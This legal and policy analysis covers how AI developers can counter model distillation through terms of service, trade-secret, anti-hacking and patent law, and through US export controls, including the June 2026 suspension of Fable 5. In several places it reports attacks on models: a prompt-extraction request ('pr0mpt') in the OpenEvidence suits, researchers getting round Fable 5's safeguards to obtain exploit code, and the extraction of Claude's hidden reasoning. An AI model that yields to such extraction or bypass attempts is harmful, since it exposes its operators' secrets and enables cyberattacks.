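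Both companies give customers whatever rights the companies have in the answers. A customer may own the answers and still break the contract by training a rival model on them.

A breach can be hard to prove without seeing what the customer did with the answers. Elon Musk, testifying about xAI's distillation, said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, notes that validation and distillation look alike from outside, because both involve large numbers of structured questions and stored answers. The difference may not matter under OpenAI's consumer terms, since a company that checks its model against ChatGPT's answers is arguably using them to develop that model.

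Anthropic's business terms limit what either side can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. A distiller that had paid $2 million in that time would owe at most another $2 million, even if the answers had saved it $50 million of research. It might owe much less, because Anthropic has already been paid for the answers. But the limit applies only as far as the law allows, and California law, which governs the contract except for customers in most of Europe, does not let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud. Anthropic might therefore recover more by suing for fraud over false identities than by suing for breach of contract. The liability limit in OpenAI's consumer terms protects only OpenAI and its partners.

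Both companies have also kept the right to ask a court for an injunction. The developer can already cut off API access by closing accounts, so an injunction would mainly be useful for stopping the use or distribution of the student model. But Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, consider it unsettled whether a breach of the terms would justify such an order.

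### Whether a court would enforce them

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that clauses against building competing models are probably unenforceable in much of the United States. They don't think the problem is that users never agreed to the terms. Most American courts enforce online terms if the user clicked to accept them, and often if the sign-in page displayed a clear link to them. In 2024 a court held that Meta's terms could not stop a company from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in, but a company that needs millions of answers to distill a model will usually need accounts.

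One problem is competition law. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals with customers only if they agree not to compete with it.

The larger problem is that the federal Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Henderson and Lemley argue that if nobody owns a copyright in a chatbot's answers, a developer should not be able to create an equivalent right through its terms of service.

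American courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to restrict the use of material in which it owns no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a telephone-directory database, although the listings had no copyright, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts still follow that decision. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim amounted to a claim over copying.

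Henderson and Lemley call distillation almost exactly the same situation as Google's display of the lyrics. The comparison is fair on ownership but less fair on use, because Google showed the public the same lyrics, while a distiller uses the teacher model's answers to train a model that will mostly write something else. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI's clause restricts a particular use rather than copying as such.

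That distinction might not protect the clause from a broader kind of pre-emption, which applies when a state-law claim obstructs the purposes of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup rejected X's attempt to stop a company from scraping and selling public posts. X's users owned the posts, and X had only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X's terms would give it a private copyright system, deprive others of fair use, and restrict material that Congress had left free to use. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training competing models has all three faults. They add that AI companies rely on fair use to train on other people's text.

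Alsup was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract between two sophisticated parties. A developer would therefore have a better claim against a large company that negotiated its own contract than against someone who opened an ordinary account.

Clauses against dangerous uses, such as writing malware or impersonating real people, are more likely to survive because they protect the public from harm and have little to do with copying. They are probably also more useful for safety. But a developer will rarely gain much by suing a criminal for breach of contract, and it can close the criminal's account without going to court.

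### People who never accepted the terms

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it. Users and researchers often post chatbots' answers in public datasets, and a developer that finds such a dataset can train on it without accepting the chatbot's terms. Somebody can also download a finished student model without accepting them. Copyright and patents can be enforced against people who never agreed to a contract, so companies would like to have those rights as well.

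Contract claims are less clear when a laboratory gets access through an intermediary. Suppose a reseller in Singapore opens 500 Claude accounts and sells access to a laboratory in Beijing. The reseller has accepted Anthropic's terms, but the laboratory may not have. Anthropic could sue the reseller, but to hold the laboratory liable it would have to show that the reseller was acting for the laboratory or that the laboratory deliberately induced the breach. Monash Lens adds that the developer must trace the accounts and measure the harm.

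Anthropic's business terms require private arbitration for most disputes. Arbitration might help Anthropic against a Chinese defendant, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, but China has joined the treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. Because arbitration is private, a dispute over distillation could also end without a published decision.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. In May 2026, Tishler found no published decision directly addressing whether distillation is trade-secret theft. The developers' main public responses have been to close accounts and complain to the government.

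### Trade secrets and the Linwei Ding case

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who knowingly acquires it by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. The owner can also sue anyone who discloses or uses the secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly.

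The weights of a hosted frontier model fit this definition well, and the developer does not have to show that a person wrote them. The claim also extends further than copyright, because a company that fine-tuned stolen weights, or trained a student model on their outputs, would probably be using the secret even if none of its own model's weights matched the originals.

The best-known criminal case about AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding was then in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and he later promoted his own venture in China. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With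 Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a brazen theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

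The case suggests that someone can go to prison for stealing AI trade secrets even without clear proof that anyone used them. But a year in prison may not deter an employee if a buyer offers them millions of dollars for a frontier model's weights.

A developer can sometimes use American trade secret law to recover for the use of its secrets abroad. In 2024 an American appeals court let Motorola claim profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned in other countries from radios containing stolen code, because Hytera had also marketed the radios in the United States. A foreign laboratory that kept stolen weights to itself and sold nothing in America would be much harder to reach.

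Publication is a worse problem because information that is widely known no longer qualifies as a trade secret. In 1999 a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs spread across the internet. An industry group sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted it, and in 2004 a California appeals court rejected a preliminary injunction against him because the information had probably become too widely known by then. If a thief put a frontier model's weights on file-sharing networks, the developer could still sue the thief, but it would have a much weaker case against someone who downloaded the weights after they had spread widely.

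### Compulife and 43 million insurance quotes

Trade-secret law normally allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works. A customer who pays for a chatbot's answers and studies them seems to be doing this. The best precedent for treating mass extraction differently is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about life-insurance quotes.

Compulife kept a database of insurance rates and let the public get individual quotes from it through a free website. Competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 an appeals court held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though each quote was public. The court reasoned that Compulife had invited people to look up as many quotes as they could by hand, but that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The website had no user agreement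 at the time, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024), so the claim did not depend on a breach of contract.

Compulife won after a second trial, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld the trade-secret ruling. JD Supra's *Is an Arrangement of Source Code Protectable?* reports that the court considered the role of each defendant, including one who had lied to get access to Compulife's software and others who had supervised the scraping or invested in the websites. A developer could use this reasoning against the managers and backers of a distillation campaign as well as the person who ran the accounts.

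Tishler can easily imagine a court applying *Compulife* to distillation. The scale is similar, since no person could have typed the millions of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But scale helps show only that the method was improper, and the developer must also show that the distiller obtained a secret.

Each insurance quote was a small piece of Compulife's database, so enough quotes made a partial copy of it, whereas an answer from Claude is not a piece of Claude's weights. Supporters of a trade-secret claim reply that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its developer spent billions of dollars on and chose to offer only through an API. That is a good description of what the distiller wants, but the developer sells the use of those abilities to every customer, and it would be difficult to define which part of them is secret.

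A trade-secret claim is more plausible for a model's hidden reasoning than for its ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks a claim over ordinary answers would very probably fail, but accepted in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete non-public reasoning. At that time, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that companies had extracted Claude's unsummarised reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a stronger claim than Sokhansanj thought, but only over the reasoning it was trying to hide at the time.

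### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

Lawsuits in 2025 could have tested whether someone can steal a secret from a chatbot by asking for it. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, accused three competitors of trying to extract its system prompt. According to OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway Medical, a founder of Pathway asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin was a beta-lactam and then told the chatbot to give its "pr0mpt", with a zero in place of the "o". Troutman (2025) reports that OpenEvidence called the system prompt its "crown jewels" in its suit against the medical network Doximity, and asks whether information can still be a trade secret if a chatbot freely gives it out.

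Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's suit, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that federal computer-access law does not cover public websites. No court decided either point, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway. OpenEvidence did not settle with Pathway and said it would pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The Doximity case was still going in November 2025. OpenEvidence did settle a separate suit against Veracity Health, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports.

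Even a victory for OpenEvidence would have had limited value to a frontier developer, because copying a system prompt does not reveal what the model's weights contain. A prompt is also easier to treat as a secret, because it is a specific document that the company tried to keep hidden.

### Reverse engineering in Europe

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, observing, studying or testing a product is a lawful way to learn its secrets if the product is publicly available or the person studying it has it lawfully. According to Recital 16 of the directive's preamble, a contract can restrict reverse engineering, but other laws can limit such contracts. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, sees no obvious reason to treat querying a public AI service differently from other reverse engineering.

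A developer could reply that the exception does not apply because its terms prohibit reverse engineering. The directive denies this exception to anyone with a valid duty not to acquire the secret, but this condition seems to apply to products in a person's possession rather than products available to the public. A court would also have to decide whether a hosted model is a "product", since the customer never receives it. The developer would still have to identify the secret that the answers revealed.

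### Computer access after *Van Buren*

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue if they meet certain conditions, which usually include losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer in Georgia looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter them. If it covered access for any forbidden purpose, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal.

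An outside hacker who copies a model's weights clearly breaks this law. An employee with permission to open the files probably does not, even when copying them for a competitor, so trade-secret law is especially important for insiders such as Ding. A paying customer who distils a model is in a similar position to Van Buren, because the customer is allowed to query the model but not for that purpose.

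Computer-access law may apply once the developer has banned the customer. Sokhansanj suggests that using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to get round a ban could be unauthorised access, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*. The defendants in that case used a state government website that was open to the public, but entered other people's credentials to obtain protected records. An appeals court upheld their convictions.

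In *Cuomo*, the defendants obtained records that no honest login would have given them, whereas a distiller with a false account gets the kind of answers any customer can get. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to distillation. Power Ventures accessed Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address. An appeals court whose decisions bind federal courts in California held that the continued access was unauthorised. A developer that wants to use computer-access law against an identifiable company should therefore send it a clear notice to stop, as well as closing its accounts.

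It is less clear whether someone breaks the law by lying on the first application, before any ban. For example, a Chinese company might use a proxy to hide that it is in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic could argue that its regional block is a closed gate, while the company could argue that the block is only another term of service.

Florida's anti-hacking law protects only computers behind a barrier such as a password. Compulife lost its claim under that law because anyone could use its quote website, although its trade-secret claim later succeeded (*Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, Southern District of Florida, 2025).

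Prosecutors can charge the people who operated the accounts, and perhaps the managers who directed them, but the access law gives a developer little help against the student model. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court associated the losses covered by the law with technical harm, such as damaged files, rather than the value of misused information. The older claim of trespass to another person's equipment has a similar limit. Hulse and colleagues note that it usually requires harm to how the system works, which a distiller that spreads its questions over thousands of accounts may not cause.

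### Patents

Hulse and colleagues think patents could be a "silver bullet". A developer could try to patent the process of distilling a novel teacher model, and the resulting student model as a product of that process, then sue even a company that had never accepted its terms. It would have to prove that the student learned from its model, perhaps with a watermark that survives training. Jenkins points out that Google and others, not Anthropic, own patents related to distillation. An American patent generally does not cover training in China. American law restricts imports of products made abroad by a patented process, but an appeals court held in 2003 that this restriction covers manufactured goods, not information, so it may not cover a file of model weights.

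### Punishing false access or owning the answers

Sokhansanj wants the government to act against fraudulent access rather than create property rights in a model's answers. Under this proposal, developers would share information about suspicious accounts and proxy networks, and guidance or a narrow exemption would protect them from competition law. The government would also help them bring computer-access cases where the facts support them. Sokhansanj worries that if criminal and national-security laws define distillation as trade-secret theft, companies could use the same definition in private lawsuits against ordinary competitors.

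Supporters of stronger rights argue that developers need a way to recover their investment. Tishler compares a reported cost of more than $2 billion for GPT-5 with DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for a final training run. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, but distillation can save money. Rules about access also depend on catching the distiller in time. Closing the false accounts does not affect a student model that already exists, but a developer that owned its model's answers might persuade a court to keep the student model off the American market.

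Such a right would also affect people who had nothing to do with the distillation. Tishler describes a start-up that builds on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it in breach of another company's terms. Cursor could be in this position, since it built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. If Anthropic owned Claude's answers, it might have a claim against Cursor, an American company whose assets a court could reach more easily than those of Moonshot, which is in Beijing. A right enforceable only against companies that knew about the distillation would be fairer, but would leave many copies of the distilled model in use.

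Sokhansanj has the better argument on competition, since developers already have bans, filters and contracts. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, would go further by voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones. That could remove clauses that discourage honest researchers and small competitors, but would make little difference to a distiller that already ignores the terms.

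The safety argument for restricting distillation is harder to dismiss. Sokhansanj would consider stronger measures if researchers showed that distillation spreads dangerous abilities. But a property right would be a strange way to stop that spread, because the owner of a model that can design a pathogen could sell a competitor permission to distil it.

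## Export controls and sanctions

Export law lets a government stop the owner of a model from selling it or giving it away abroad, whereas copyright, contract and trade-secret law leave the owner free to do so. The US Commerce Department used this power in June 2026 on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide the same day.

### What counts as an export

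The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending any of these out of the country is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence.

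Emailing a file of weights to Paris is an export, whether the file counts as software or technology. An answer from a hosted model is harder to classify because the weights stay where they are and the customer receives only text. In three advisory opinions on remote access, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat using software over a network as an export as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Open weights are mostly outside the regulations, which generally do not apply to software and technology that the owner has published.

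| What a foreign company gets | Usual treatment before 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for China and some other countries | Licence needed for five more countries from November 2026 |
| Private weights | No specific control | Specific control issued in January 2025, never enforced, repealed in November 2026 |
| Published weights | Outside the regulations | None |
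| Answers from a hosted model | Not an export | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Time on chips in a foreign data centre | Apparently not an export, though BIS now disagrees | Licence needed above a threshold from November 2026 |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned the sale of chips, but it also contained the first American export control written specifically for model weights. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to export them, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies. A companion rule would have extended the control to certain weights trained abroad on advanced chips.

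The control would have applied to little at first, because Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations, came out a month after the rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date from which companies generally had to comply.

The rule exempted published weights of any size. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but could have published them worldwide without one. This looks perverse as a safety measure but makes more sense as export law, which controls transfers to particular people and places and can do little once everyone has the item. The exemption also avoided a dispute over free speech.

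The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The parts it removed include entry 4E091 and its companion rule, according to National Law Review (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

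No US export control now applies specifically to model weights. Private weights are still subject to the general restrictions on software and technology, so a developer needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer. Developers can make most other transfers of private weights without a licence, even if training took far more than 10^26 operations.

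### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes what followed to their report.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend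 access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available. The shutdown affected every product built on the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check for software that sent requests to Fable 5 automatically, since a foreign employee might be using the model without knowing it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

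On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Mayer Brown reports that on the same day another developer said it was giving its new models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request.

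Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to tell officials about significant ways round the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

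Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Adding the classifier changed the product and did not require a change to the weights of Fable 5.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had acted on its own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". Members of Congress asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler declined to confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

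Officials have a reasonable argument for acting quickly. When they learn of a gap in the safeguards of a very capable hacking model, they cannot know at once how large it is. They can reverse a suspension two weeks later, unlike an attack on a power grid.

Anthropic replied that the hole was small. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests are right, almost everything the order withheld was available to attackers elsewhere, including from a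 Chinese developer to whom the letter did not apply.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that the standard officials applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if they applied it to everyone. Some members of Congress had similar concerns. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of Claude. That dispute does not show that the June order was a reprisal, but a published explanation of the order would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

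Another problem is that the order sorted users by nationality, even though a method for getting round safeguards works equally well for an American criminal. The order did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checks passports could comply with a similar order by cutting off a Canadian lawyer while still serving an American fraudster.

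### Whether the department had the power

The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

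Mayer Brown calls parts of the government's position novel. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information required for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. A blueprint for a missile engine clearly qualifies because someone needs it to build the engine. It is hard to name anything that requires Fable 5 in this way, although the model can help with many tasks.

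BIS had also never treated giving people access to a model as an export. Doing so contradicts the three advisory opinions, which were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The 2018 act helps the government because it allows an interim control in the form of a notice to one person. But that power applies to technologies identified through an interagency process with public comment, and Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The military-intelligence provision requires no such process, but it concerns particular countries, and the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. An order limited to users in China and Russia would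 have been much easier to defend.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington; Anthropic was not a party. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)).

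*Legion LegalTech v. United States* would have faced a serious obstacle, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion had at least a respectable argument that the department had exceeded its powers. But it dropped the case once the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether access to a hosted model can be an export.

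The government can therefore send another such letter, and a developer that receives one will probably comply before contesting it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June executive order. That threat may be enough to make companies comply without a judgment. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government.

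### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in another country. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought much of this business under export control. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this suggests that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

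Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign customers. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing power to such customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

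The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 units (990 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS combines the totals of data centres that share work, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a training run over several buildings.

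At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which is too long for a Chinese company to train a frontier model. The same chips could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. Fine-tuning that model on the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, at 2,000 tokens each, would take about seven hours. The reinforcement learning that usually follows would add a great deal of time, but the rule will do more to prevent large training runs than to stop a company from learning from Claude's answers.

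Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the clause that brings the rule closest to controlling models. The clause also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a company in Shanghai. The start-up is not a restricted customer, but its client is, so the chip supplier needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such an arrangement is highly probable, and a data centre's refusal to provide information about its customers can count against the supplier. It is less clear how the clause would apply if the start-up published the model and the Shanghai company downloaded it.

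BIS may have trouble defending this rule in court for the same reason as the June letter. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has still not become law. BIS now says its rules have restricted such rentals since October 2023, when it barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this will surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law. The new rule is easier to defend than the June letter in one respect, because it attaches its conditions to physical chips, which BIS certainly can control, whereas Anthropic had shipped nothing.

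The rule makes it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to train large models and to run them for many customers. It does not affect chips made in China, and Alibaba, for one, is counting on its own chips. The government tightened its control of the hardware used to produce models at the same time as it repealed the control on weights, its only specific control on finished models.

### The White House memorandum and the bills on distillation

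On 23 April 2026, a White House memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies accused mostly China-based organisations of distillation campaigns against American models (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026)). The administration promised to work with American companies to identify these campaigns and to find ways to punish those responsible. But the memorandum did not name a company, as Defense One (2026) noted, and imposed no penalty. IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger action, asked the White House in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) to state which legal powers it meant to use.

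The most developed of several bills in Congress on the subject is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0 a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract the abilities of closed American models and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them. The draft that Bloomberg saw was aimed at organisations in China and Russia (The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*), so it would not cover American companies that distil one another's models.

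The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle but criticises its definition of extraction for relying heavily on violations of terms of service. This is a good objection, because a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes, so OpenAI or Anthropic could partly decide who was at risk of federal sanctions. American courts might also refuse to enforce the same terms in a private lawsuit. A definition based on using false identities or evading a ban would avoid both problems and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

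On 5 August, four senators from both parties introduced a counterpart, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). It went to the banking committee.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on 22 October, is milder and would impose no penalties. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with the industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of agreeing on them, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for reaching agreement. Shared standards might still do more than sanctions in the short term, because distillers blocked by one developer tend to move to a less careful one.

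None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. All of these bills, like those on frontier models, will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends.

### Threats to blacklist the distillers

Officials and legislators mention the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, more often than any other sanction. Anyone supplying a listed company with items covered by the export regulations needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. Republicans on the House's China committee want the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list.

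BIS does not appear to have added any company to the Entity List for distillation. When Kessler testified in July, it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. On 23 November it moved to add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign. But BIS cited a significant risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would challenge it, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

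Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would probably change less than one might expect. Moonshot already needs a licence for the most advanced American chips. *Legion* left open whether access to a hosted model is an export. If it is, American developers such as Anthropic would need a licence to answer Moonshot's questions; otherwise, the listing would not cover those answers. Anthropic does not want Moonshot as a customer anyway, and a distiller that already uses false accounts would presumably go on using them. The Entity List also restricts only what people supply to a company, so Americans could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3.

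Just Security favours a gradual escalation that could include sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. They would hurt a company that sells to Americans or wants foreign investors, as Moonshot does. They could also disrupt American businesses, because Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement, and full sanctions could make signing it illegal.

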